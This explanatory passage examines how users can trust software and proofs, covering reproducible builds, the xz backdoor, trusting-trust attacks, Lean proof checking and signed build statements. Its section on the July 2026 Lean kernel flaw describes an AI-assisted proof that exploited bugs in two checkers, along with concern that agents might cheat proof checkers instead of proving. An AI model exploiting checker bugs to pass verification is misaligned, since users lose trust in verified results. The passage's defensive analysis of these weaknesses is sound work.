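Developers have tools for finding these problems. A file system called disorderfs shuffles the order of files, so a build that depends on the order fails to reproduce. Another tool, diffoscope, unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ.

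### How rebuilders compare their results

When Debian's servers build a package, they record the build environment in a file. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, uses that record to recreate the environment, taking old versions of tools from an archive where necessary. It then rebuilds the package and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. Anyone can run a copy of rebuilderd, the program that organises this work.

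*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports that in May 2026, on x86-64 processors, 97.2% of the packages in Debian's next release matched, as did 95.6% of those in the current stable release. The share was only 82.7% for security updates to the stable release, though that figure is based on few packages, 15 of which failed. This gap matters more than its size suggests, because users are told to install security updates without delay.

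Debian has also started to enforce reproducibility. Gevers announced on 10 May in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now holds back new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

Other large collections do well too. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 historical snapshots of nixpkgs, the collection behind the distribution NixOS, and compared each result with the copy the project had originally published. The share that matched exactly rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023, while the collection kept growing. Embedded dates still caused about 15% of the failures, even though nixpkgs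 sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH by default.

Packages that developers upload to a language's own registry are reproducible far less often. The July 2026 report by Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, summarises a study of 12,180 popular Python releases. Only 15.4% or 19.1% of the rebuilt packages were identical to the published ones, depending on the rebuilding tool. The researchers propose removing differences that they consider harmless before comparing the packages. With this method, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source match, but the user has to trust the rules for what counts as harmless.

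A build can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app collection F-Droid had once reproduced. Only 83% could still be built, mostly because dependencies had disappeared, and 94% of those were identical, so about 78% of all the versions could be reproduced again. Anyone who wants a proof to remain useful for years therefore has to archive the build tools along with the source.

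### How many people compare

Levsen counts about five rebuilderd installations for the distribution Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. One of Levsen's slides reads, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" In 2024, Drexel and colleagues found that most of the few testing platforms belonged to the Reproducible Builds project. They set up their own platform for Arch Linux, and it exposed a security-relevant packaging mistake in 16 packages related to Certbot, a widely used program for installing website certificates.

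Users can check packages without rebuilding them. The tool debian-repro-status queries a rebuilder about every package on a computer. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages had not been reproduced. That is a good result overall, but an attacker would need to tamper with only one of those 60 packages to compromise the computer.

The tool reports but doesn't block anything. Its developer, kpcyrd, wrote another tool, repro-threshold, to block packages. Debian (2026) describes it as a threshold-based add-on for Debian's package manager. With a threshold of three, for example, the user would accept a package only if three rebuilders had reproduced it.

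Such a threshold works only if the rebuilders are independent. kpcyrd's *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* (2026) announces support for several rebuilders at once. Two of the addresses in one of its examples belong to the same Debian service, so counting addresses would overstate the number of parties. kpcyrd hesitated to display such a count.

*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system for nixpkgs in which volunteers' computers sign the digests of whatever they build and send them to a shared database. The system had collected more than 150,000 reports from a small group of users. Malka and Engelen consider monitoring at this scale "largely unsolved", and their system still depends on one central server.

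Apparently no one has published a count of the people who check these results before installing software. They are probably a small minority, since there are so few rebuilders. People who don't check still benefit, because a single rebuilder who reports a mismatch can warn everyone, but only after the package has been published.

### What rebuilding would have shown about xz

In March 2024, the developer Andres Freund noticed that logins to some Debian machines took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression library, and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The program that accepts remote logins loads this library indirectly on Debian and several other distributions. The backdoor replaced a function that checks login keys, so someone with a particular key could run commands on the machine.

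One of the library's maintainers had planted the backdoor in two places. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, the packed copies of the source that maintainers publish for each version. An extra line in a build file extracted the hidden code and linked it into the library, but only when building a Debian or RPM package on x86-64 Linux with GCC and the GNU linker. According to Freund, building from the repository would not have activated the backdoor.

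An ordinary rebuild would have reproduced the backdoored xz package. Distributions built xz from the release archive, so a rebuilder with the same archive and environment would have run the same script and got the same bytes. Rebuilding detects changes introduced during the steps that the rebuilder repeats, such as those made by malware on a distribution's build server.

Comparing the release archive with the repository can be hard because archives often contain generated files, such as manuals and configuration scripts, that aren't in the repository. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, therefore proposes building the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the binaries. If the extra files are harmless, the binaries should be identical.

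Malka tried this on the backdoored version. The two binaries matched on NixOS because the script had not modified the library. NixOS builds neither Debian nor RPM packages, and the script acts only in such builds. When Malka set a variable that RPM builds use, the library built from the release archive was 258 KB and the one built from the repository was 210 KB. So the method detects such a backdoor only if someone tries it under the conditions that the attacker chose. Distributions that the attacker targeted would have met those conditions in their normal builds.

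Another approach is to make the archive itself reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL does, so that anyone can generate it from the repository and compare the result with the published copy. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, argues that people could then spend their auditing time on the source instead of on the differences between the archive and the repository. They would still have to find the malicious test files, which were in the public repository.

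A proof of xz's C code would not have prevented the attack either. The line that activated the malicious code was in a build script, and the code itself was in data files. The proof would have remained valid for the C code while the build added the malicious code to the library.

### A backdoor that is in no source file

In a 1984 prize lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a backdoor that reading source code cannot reveal. Two Air Force reviewers, Karger and Schell, had published the idea ten years earlier. The attack works because developers normally compile a new version of a compiler with an older version of the same compiler.

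The attacker first adds two rules to the compiler's source:

- When compiling the login program, also insert code that accepts a secret password.
- When compiling the compiler, also insert both of these rules.

The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and deletes the two rules from the source. The source of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but whenever someone compiles the clean compiler source, the old binary inserts the rules into the new one. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, ACSAC 2005) reports that Thompson tried this and gained complete control of another system, whose owners never noticed.

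Independent rebuilders would not notice it either. To get identical bytes, they must all use the same compiler version, and they normally download the same compiler binary. If that binary contains the two rules, every rebuilder produces the same backdoored login program, and all the digests match.

### Compiling the compiler twice

David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. Here A is the suspect compiler binary, s is its published source, T is the second compiler, and A(s) is the file that A produces from s. Before the test, one checks that the suspect compiler reproduces itself, so that A(s) = A. A backdoored compiler also passes this check, because it inserts its backdoor again when it compiles s.

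1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, B = T(s). Its bytes differ from A's, because T chooses different instructions, but B should behave as s prescribes.
2. Compile s again, this time with B. The result is C = B(s).
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A was compiled faithfully from its source, then A and B are two translations of the same source, so they produce the same output from the same input. Therefore B(s) = A(s), and C = A.

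If A contains Thompson's rules, however, C will not match A. T presumably does not insert the rules, so B is clean. C, which B compiles from the clean source s, is therefore also clean and lacks the extra instructions in A.

The first compilation alone would show nothing, since B differs from A in either case. The second compilation removes the differences caused by T's choice of instructions.

T can be slow, old or buggy, as long as it translates s correctly and doesn't contain a backdoor that recognises s and inserts the same code. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way, and do so again for every other compiler that someone might choose as T.

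*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on a small C compiler, a Lisp compiler and GCC. A mismatch can come from an attack, but also from a timestamp or from undefined behaviour in the compiler's source that the two compilers translate differently. A match shows only that the compiler binary corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source to check for backdoors.

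### Starting from 357 bytes

Another answer is to stop depending on an old compiler binary. In a bootstrappable build, developers start from a program small enough to examine by hand and build everything else from source. In the approach Malka describes for the distributions Guix and NixOS, a tiny binary builds a minimal assembler, which builds a better assembler, and so on up to a simple C compiler and finally GCC. The starting program in Guix is 357 bytes, about 27 times the size of the compiled `clamp`.

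An expert can check 357 bytes instruction by instruction, which nobody could do with GCC's binary. But the later stages are large programs whose source also needs auditing, and the first stages run on an existing operating system and processor, which could interfere with the build. CakeML's developers also avoid relying on an old compiler binary, but they do so by evaluating their compiler inside a proof checker.

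Bootstrapping can also create new dependencies. NixOS used the maintainer's release archive of xz because xz has to be available early, to unpack the source of other programs. Building xz from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, whose own build depends on xz. The release archive avoided this circular dependency because it already contained the files that autoconf would have generated, but it also contained the malicious script.

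### When the source matches and the program is still wrong

A compiler can have bugs even if no one has tampered with it, and everyone who rebuilds a program with it will reproduce the resulting errors. For programs on the Ethereum blockchain, the website Etherscan compiles the source a developer submits, using the settings the developer names, and shows a green tick if the result matches the bytecode on the chain.

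HackerNoon's *Exploiting a Solidity Optimizer Bug That Removes Storage Writes* describes an experiment with a known bug in the Solidity compiler. Versions 0.8.13 to 0.8.16 have an optimisation that deletes a write to storage if a later write replaces the value anyway. With certain settings, it overlooks that the program may stop in between:

```
1   limit = new      the compiler deletes this write
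2   stop             the call ends here, successfully
3   limit = new      the program never gets here
```

According to the source, the call changes the limit in line 1, but in the compiled program it has no effect. In a real contract, line 2 would be inside a helper function that appears to validate the input.

The experimenter built a savings contract, and Etherscan gave it the green tick that marks verified source code. The contract's owner sets a withdrawal fee up to a maximum, which starts at 100%. On a public test network, the owner called the function that lowers the maximum to 3%. The call succeeded but left the maximum at 100%. The owner could therefore still raise the fee to 100%, and a user who had deposited 0.01 ether got nothing back.

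The bug is hard to exploit. It doesn't affect the tables in which contracts usually keep balances, and it disappears if the contract calls another between the two writes. A careful reader would also notice the odd helper function and the absence of the contract's usual notice of the change. The Solidity team fixed the bug in version 0.8.17, but anyone can still compile with an older version and get a green tick.

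This case is worse for a user who relies on proofs than for one who only reads the source. A proof that the call sets the new limit would be correct, the source would match the one that was proved, and every rebuild would match the deployed bytes. Only a verified compiler, translation validation or a proof about the bytecode would have exposed the fault.

### A proof that the compiler ran

Rebuilding takes effort because the user or a rebuilder has to recreate the whole build environment. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) replace rebuilding with a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler turned a particular source file into a particular output.

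Ron and Monperrus run the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that executes machine instructions and proves that it did so correctly. For each instruction, the machine writes equations that link the state before it to the state after it. For an addition, the equations require that the target register holds the sum and that nothing else has changed except the program counter. The machine encodes the equations for the whole run as polynomials, which lets a checker confirm them without repeating the run. The probability that the checker misses a false step is negligible. "Zero-knowledge" refers to the option of keeping the data secret, which they don't need.

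Their protocol has three phases:

1. **Agreement.** The builder and the user agree on a compiler binary and compute a digest of its code and data.
2. **Compilation.** The builder runs this compiler in the virtual machine. The result is a receipt with the digest of the source, the compiled output and the proof.
3. **Checking.** The user computes the digest of the published source, compares it with the one in the receipt, and checks the proof against the digest of the agreed compiler.

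Ron and Monperrus used ChibiCC, a C compiler of about 10,000 lines that its developer wrote for teaching, and a virtual machine called RISC Zero. They compiled 200 random programs from Csmith and 52 files from two cryptographic libraries.

| | Random programs (200) | OpenSSL (31 files) | libsodium (21 files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compilation, median | 0.009 s | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Compilation with proof, median | 79 s | 81 s | 82 s |
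| Checking the proof, median | 50 s | 49 s | 49 s |
| Largest receipt | 114 MB | 2.7 MB | 9.2 MB |

They also changed the compiler, the source or the output, and tried to reuse a receipt for a different file. The checker rejected every attempt, as expected from the design, since each attempt changed something the proof is tied to.

For these files, checking a receipt takes thousands of times longer than compiling the source again. Ron and Monperrus stress that checking is faster than proving, but a user would compare checking with rebuilding. The method would be worthwhile only where rebuilding is difficult, for instance because the environment is hard to recreate. It could also help when a company keeps its source secret but lets an auditor publish the digest, because the check requires the digest and not the source itself.

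Proving is still too slow for larger programs. The slowest random program, from 83 KB of source, took 979 seconds to prove, roughly 15,000 times as long as an ordinary compilation. At that ratio, a build that normally takes an hour would take about 20 months on the same machine. Ron and Monperrus expect proving to become much faster, as it has in recent years.

The system also handles only single files and stops at assembly code, so an ordinary assembler and linker still produce the binary. It can't handle embedded assembly or other features that ChibiCC doesn't support, which rules out many of the fastest cryptographic routines. The user has to trust the virtual machine and the cryptography behind the proof.

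A receipt establishes which compiler ran, but that compiler may still contain a bug or Thompson's backdoor. Ron and Monperrus built their copy of ChibiCC with an ordinary GCC, which could have inserted such a backdoor. If someone ran CompCert in a machine that produces receipts, the receipt would show that CompCert had produced the output, and CompCert's theorem would show that the output refines the source. Nobody appears to have done this yet. Running an ordinary build inside a trusted execution environment is much faster, but the user then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

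### Tying the rebuild to the proof

Rebuilding a binary can confirm that it came from the proved source only if the rebuild starts from the same files that the proof covers. Suppose someone has proved version 1.0 of a library, and a distribution adds a one-line patch before compiling it. The proof is still valid, and everyone who rebuilds the patched source gets the same binary, but the proof doesn't cover the patched library that the distribution's users run.

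To rule this out, a user needs three digests to match:

- the digest of the source that the proof checker read and the digest of the source that the rebuilders compiled,
- the digest of the binary that the rebuilders obtained and the digest of the installed file,
- the digest of the compiler that the rebuilders used and the digest of one that the user has reason to trust.

The source digest has to cover the entire source tree, including build scripts and test data, because the xz backdoor was in those files. The compiler options must match too. For example, seL4's binary proof doesn't carry over to a different optimisation level.

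Users have to do more work when the proved code isn't the code that people compile. HACL*'s published C, for example, is generated by a tool from the proved code. A user who rebuilds the binary from that C confirms only that the binary came from the C. To connect the binary to the proof, the user would have to start from the proved code and generate the C again.

Proof checkers and Debian's build records don't yet use a common format for these digests, so a user has to collect and compare them by hand unless a signed statement brings them together. If the comparison succeeds, the user no longer has to trust the person or server that built the binary. The user still has to trust that the rebuilders are independent, that their machines are sound, and that the compiler has no backdoors. Unless the compiler is verified or someone has validated its output, the user also has to trust that it translated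 this program correctly. Every rebuild will match even if an untrusted author hides code in parts of the source tree that the proof doesn't cover, or chooses a compiler version with a bug that the program triggers.

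## How can a user know that the proof was really checked?

Matching digests can connect an installed file to the source or the bytes that a theorem is about, but they don't show that anyone proved the theorem. A supplier who advertises a program as "verified in Lean" may have skipped part of the check, proved something weaker or exploited a bug in the proof checker, so a careful user repeats the check.

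Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest authors, who want a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or break the checker. It advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This precaution is sensible even if most such proofs are honest attempts, because the user cannot tell which ones are.

In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

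1. Does the formal statement match the claim in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

### Reading the statement

Buzzard gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, although nobody could prove it. Anthropic's proof of the real theorem, published in September 2026, is over 13 million lines long, but its final statement takes only a few lines. That statement, quoted in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), correctly requires a, b and c to be positive.

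Other statements depend on much longer definitions. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. Theorems about compiled programs can have the same problem. The Signal proofs, for example, depend on long specifications and a machine model.

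An author can also publish a valid proof that establishes less than the headline suggests. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. They also argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof. That mismatch would matter little to a program's user, who only needs a valid proof of the right statement. The ambiguity matters more, because software requirements also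 begin as prose.

### Building the proof in isolation

Lean lets authors program their own notation and methods of finding proofs, so compiling a Lean project runs code its author wrote. That code could delete the user's files or tamper with the checker. Buzzard therefore put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access, before trying to compile it.

His machine quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled. According to the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), the compilation took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

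Lean's manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Detects an unfinished proof of this theorem | An unfinished proof of another theorem that this one uses |
| List of axioms | Detects unfinished proofs and extra assumptions anywhere in the chain | A theorem inserted without going through the kernel |
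| Replay of the stored proofs | Sends every stored proof through the kernel again | Malformed proof files, or code that changes what the statement means |
| Comparison with a reference statement | Builds in a sandbox and can use several kernels | A bug that affects all the kernels, a hole in the sandbox, or a wrong reference statement |

The tick marks are meant for everyday work. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them beside a short, nonsensical proof in Lean 4.33.1. A flaw outside the kernel caused this, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version.

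The list of axioms that a proof depends on is more informative. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, and an unfinished proof adds another, `sorryAx`. Since version 4.29, each calculation that a proof delegates to compiled code through `native_decide` also adds its own axiom, so a user can see where a proof relies on Lean's compiler and reject the proof. Separate checkers can't confirm these calculations because they don't have access to the compiler.

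Even an honest list can become outdated. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a self-audit, based on Buzzard's questions, of the 26 Lean files on a website written by AI agents. Although nobody had changed the files, two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in other files used an axiom that, according to the site, they didn't need. Thirteen sentences on the site also overstated what the files proved. After the repairs, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but no kernel could have found the thirteen overstatements. Someone who publishes a proof should therefore name the exact version of Lean, and someone who relies on the proof should read the theorem instead of the description.

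### Agreeing on the theorem in advance

The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. Before seeing any proof, the user writes a reference file with the definitions and the theorem. For `clamp` it could look like this:

```lean
def clamp (x lo hi : Int) : Int :=
  let y := if x < lo then lo else x
  if y > hi then hi else y

theorem clamp_correct (x lo hi : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    (x < lo → clamp x lo hi = lo) ∧
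    (x > hi → clamp x lo hi = hi) ∧
    (lo ≤ x → x ≤ hi → clamp x lo hi = x) := sorry
```

The arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and `sorry` stands for the missing proof. The supplier returns a file with the same theorem and a proof.

Suppose the program, and therefore the user's definition, had `y < hi` by mistake in the third line. The theorem would be false, but a dishonest supplier could correct the definition in their own file and prove the theorem there. The theorem would have the same text but would be about a different program. Comparator rejects this file because it checks that the statement and every definition the statement depends on match the user's.

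Comparator also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It builds the supplier's file in a sandbox, exports the proof as data, and has the kernels check that data outside the sandbox, where the supplier's code can't interfere. This separation protected comparator users from a kernel bug that an attacker could exploit only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) released a fix for the bug on 22 July 2026.

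Isolation takes time, and some tools don't use it. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* also compares a proof with a reference statement, but it trusts the Lean environment in which the supplier's code runs. Its documentation warns that a creative adversary could exploit this and recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code.

For a theorem about a binary, the reference file must also contain the program's bytes. The user should copy those bytes from the file they intend to run. If the supplier provides both the reference file and the proof, comparator shows only that the two agree.

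### The kernel flaw of July 2026

All these checks rely on a kernel. Lean's other parts are much larger, but if one of them produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. People thought a small kernel was enough because experts could review it. Its remaining bugs also seemed unlikely to matter, since an honest author would have to trigger one by accident and then fail to notice that they had proved something false.

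In *Riemann con leche*, Lean developer Breitner (2026) reports that this approach worked well for many years. In 2026, however, AI models became very good at finding bugs in kernels, and some people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The proof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, but Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that another developer wrote in a different programming language.

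De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs and both accepted the proof. The developer of nanoda had already fixed its bug, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old. Kiran Gopinathan reported the Lean bug on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could defeat comparator too.

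Kumar believes nanoda's bug became public at about the same time by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Either way, the proof shows that someone with a capable model can combine bugs in two checkers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to. This is reassuring about agents acting on their own, but a supplier could still ask one for an exploit.

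### How much a second kernel helps

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, doubts that separate checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson 2026), he says he knows of no case in which one found an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He criticizes the design of systems like Lean, whose kernels contain rules for complicated data types. HOL Light and HOL4 derive such features from a few basic rules, so a mistake in the derivation can't make a false theorem pass. He recommends these two systems to anyone concerned mainly with soundness.

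Two days later, de Moura reported evidence on the other side. After the July bug, OpenAI helped search Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in security. The search found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. This doesn't contradict Paulson, because the bugs were found by the AI and not through a disagreement between checkers over someone's proof. But an attacker who knew only those bugs would have failed against a user who also ran nanoda.

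If a user checks a proof with several kernels, an attacker needs a single proof that gets past all of them. That is harder than getting past one kernel, but how much harder depends on how different the kernels are. For example, another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied the design of that part. The user also needs current versions of the kernels, as the old copy of nanoda showed.

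*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean 4.35.0 includes four additional kernels, and that the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project's proofs through all of them. A public collection has 36 checkers. But an attacker can also download the checkers and test a forged proof in private until they all accept it.

### Checkers that have themselves been proved correct

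A proof about the checker would rule out whole classes of bugs, including those nobody has found yet. One of the new Lean kernels, con-leche, has such a proof. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

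This guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt, and that the official Lean kernel correctly accepted the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let an invalid proof through. Checking the same proof with nanoda would reduce this risk.

The proof covers con-leche's source code but not its binary. Lean's ordinary compiler and runtime produce that binary, and fuzzing lean-zip found a memory bug in the same runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas to prove that the translation, called con-ron, refines the original algorithm. Someone who runs both is protected unless the Lean and Rust toolchains fail in compatible ways.

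Candle, a version of HOL Light that runs on the verified compiler CakeML, avoids this gap. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a proof in HOL4 that every fact Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. The proof covers the compiler too, because Candle uses CakeML to compile proof scripts while it runs. So if the machine behaves as the proof assumes, no programming mistake in Candle's kernel can make it export a false theorem.

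The guarantee applies to what Candle exports, which means what it sends through a special output channel that only the kernel controls. By default, this output appears on the screen with everything else the program prints, so a hostile script could print a line that merely looks like a theorem. The user can tell the two apart by sending the kernel's output to a separate file, which requires changing a short C file and rebuilding. That C file is outside the proof, like the wrapper around other CakeML programs.

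Candle can check only proofs written for HOL Light, and it doesn't yet support all of that system's libraries. Amazon's proofs about its cryptographic routines are in HOL Light, so they are good candidates for checking with Candle. Candle can't check the 2026 proofs by Anthropic, Zellic or DeepMind, which are in Rocq or Lean.

As checkers become harder to defeat, a hostile author has more reason to look for flaws in the specification or the machine model instead.

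### Replaying very large proofs

Replaying a proof can take much less computation than building it. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The user first needs the proof in a form that the checker can read. For an untrusted Lean project, the user must build the proof in a sandbox and export it. This takes a machine as large as the one Buzzard borrowed, even if the final replay is fast. Buzzard ran comparator on the Fermat proof and the proof passed, so an independent check at that size is possible. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with over a billion. He writes that the present method won't scale to that size, and that Lean needs a more compact export format and checkers that recheck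 only what has changed.

Proofs about software can be easier to divide. Anthropic and Theorem proved a separate theorem for each fuzz test, with about 750,000 lines of proof on average. Someone who uses one library needs only the proofs about that library. But the proofs for most of the libraries are not public, so outsiders can't recheck them.

People without a large machine have to rely on somebody else's check. They need to know who ran it, on which files and with which kernels. A signed record can include this information.

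### Proofs accepted before a fix

A newly discovered kernel bug weakens the evidence for earlier theorems until someone replays their proofs in a corrected kernel. The July bug posed little risk to ordinary Lean proofs, because Lean's normal input checks would have stopped the faulty code before it reached the kernel unless an author deliberately bypassed them. For a proof from an unknown author, acceptance before 28 July is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the proof again since. The lean-zip theorem also predates the fix, so a user who depends on it has good reason to replay its proof, although nothing suggests that Claude cheated.

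If one lemma fails the replay, every theorem that uses it is no longer proved. If the lemma is part of a compiler's proof, every program whose guarantee relies on that compiler is also in doubt, even if the program's own proof is valid. These programs may still work correctly, but their users have only tests and reviews as evidence.

A failed replay can also have a harmless cause, such as the changes in Lean that broke two of Artificial Wasteland's files. To find out whether the cause is harmless, the user needs the original version of Lean and of every library the proof used. An exported proof is easier to keep because it doesn't depend on how a particular version of Lean processes the source. Isabelle normally doesn't store such a proof, so its users have to rerun the original source files.

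A user who has written the reference statement, built the proof in a sandbox and replayed it in several current kernels no longer has to trust the proof's author or the author's report of the check. The user still has to trust the sandbox, the comparison tool, the logic and the computer that ran the check. An untrusted author could still exploit an undiscovered bug common to all the kernels, or a mistake in the agreed statement or its definitions. With Candle, the user doesn't have to trust the kernel's code, but does have to trust HOL4, the machine model and the small amount of unproved C.

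## What does a signed statement about a proof add?

When users can't check a proof themselves, someone else can check it and sign a statement that identifies the file, the theorem and the checker that accepted the proof. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false.

### The format and the signature

Developers already sign many kinds of claims about software in a format called in-toto. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has four parts:

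- `_type`, the version of the format
- `subject`, a list of files with their digests
- `predicateType`, the kind of claim
- `predicate`, the content of the claim

In a build record, for example, the subject is the finished package, and the content includes the source repository and the build platform. Because the subject contains a digest, nobody can attach the statement to a different file unnoticed. The in-toto software library reports an error if one of these parts is missing, but it can't check whether the content is true.

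An envelope holds the statement and one or more signatures. The signatures cover both the statement and a label for its format, so nobody can present the signed bytes as another kind of document.

Signing keys that developers keep for years are worth stealing. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for them. A developer or a build server logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The signer uses the key and throws it away. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, and the time of the entry shows that the certificate was still valid when the signature was recorded.

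The log is a Merkle tree, like the list of deposits in Ethereum's deposit contract, and its operator can only add entries. To prove that one entry is among a billion, the operator needs to supply only about 30 digests, because 2^30 is just over a billion. If users accept only logged statements, a signer can't give one victim a false statement without leaving a public trace. But somebody has to watch the log for false statements, because Sigstore doesn't check whether the claims in it are true.

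### Malicious packages with valid build records

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that defines levels for build records. Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built. At level 2, a hosted build platform produces and signs the record, so an attacker can't forge one for a source repository they don't control. Level 3 adds isolation, so no build can influence another or reach the signing key.

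On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, under the name of TanStack, a widely used set of web-development libraries. SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers had planted code in a cache that TanStack's real release process later used. Their code took the process's temporary login token and used it to sign the packages. The signatures were valid, and the records correctly identified the repository and the release process.

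CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the attack the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid build records. According to Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2*, in earlier attacks by the same worm, which began to spread in 2025, the attackers stole npm login tokens and published packages under the victims' accounts.

Vectra AI describes the TanStack records as SLSA level 3. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in records reach only level 2 and that a platform with real isolation would have stopped this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but the shared cache supports its account.

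Isolation would not have helped in June, when, according to Unit 42, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to add malicious code to the company's repositories. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they put a counterfeit release process on temporary branches and used it to publish at least 32 packages with valid build records. In July, attackers released five malicious package versions of AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) found that the build records accurately identified the repository, the version of the source and the build process, but nobody at AsyncAPI had authorised the change to the source.

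Independent rebuilders could have caught the May attack, because the malicious code came from the cache and a clean build would have produced different files. In July the malicious code was in the source identified in the records, so rebuilding from that source would probably have produced matching files.

In late July, GitHub, which owns npm, described its countermeasures in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026), but the attacks continued. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in August, all with valid records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September.

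A signed statement about a proof helps only users whose software checks it, and many users' software doesn't check the files it downloads. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect malicious code that a compromised repository had added to a package. Only two verified every package they downloaded.

### No standard claim type for proofs

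The maintainers of in-toto vet claim types for common purposes and accept proposals for new ones. Xygeni's *Attestation format* lists types for vulnerability reports, test results, runtime traces and verification summaries. Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* lists the types built into Sigstore's signing tool, cosign, including those for build records, lists of components and vulnerability scans. Gradle, which makes build software, has added its own types, for example to record the repositories where a package was published.

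None of these types covers formal proofs, and no project appears to have deployed one that does. Despite its name, a "verification summary" means only that someone has checked a file against a set of policies, such as which build platforms are acceptable.

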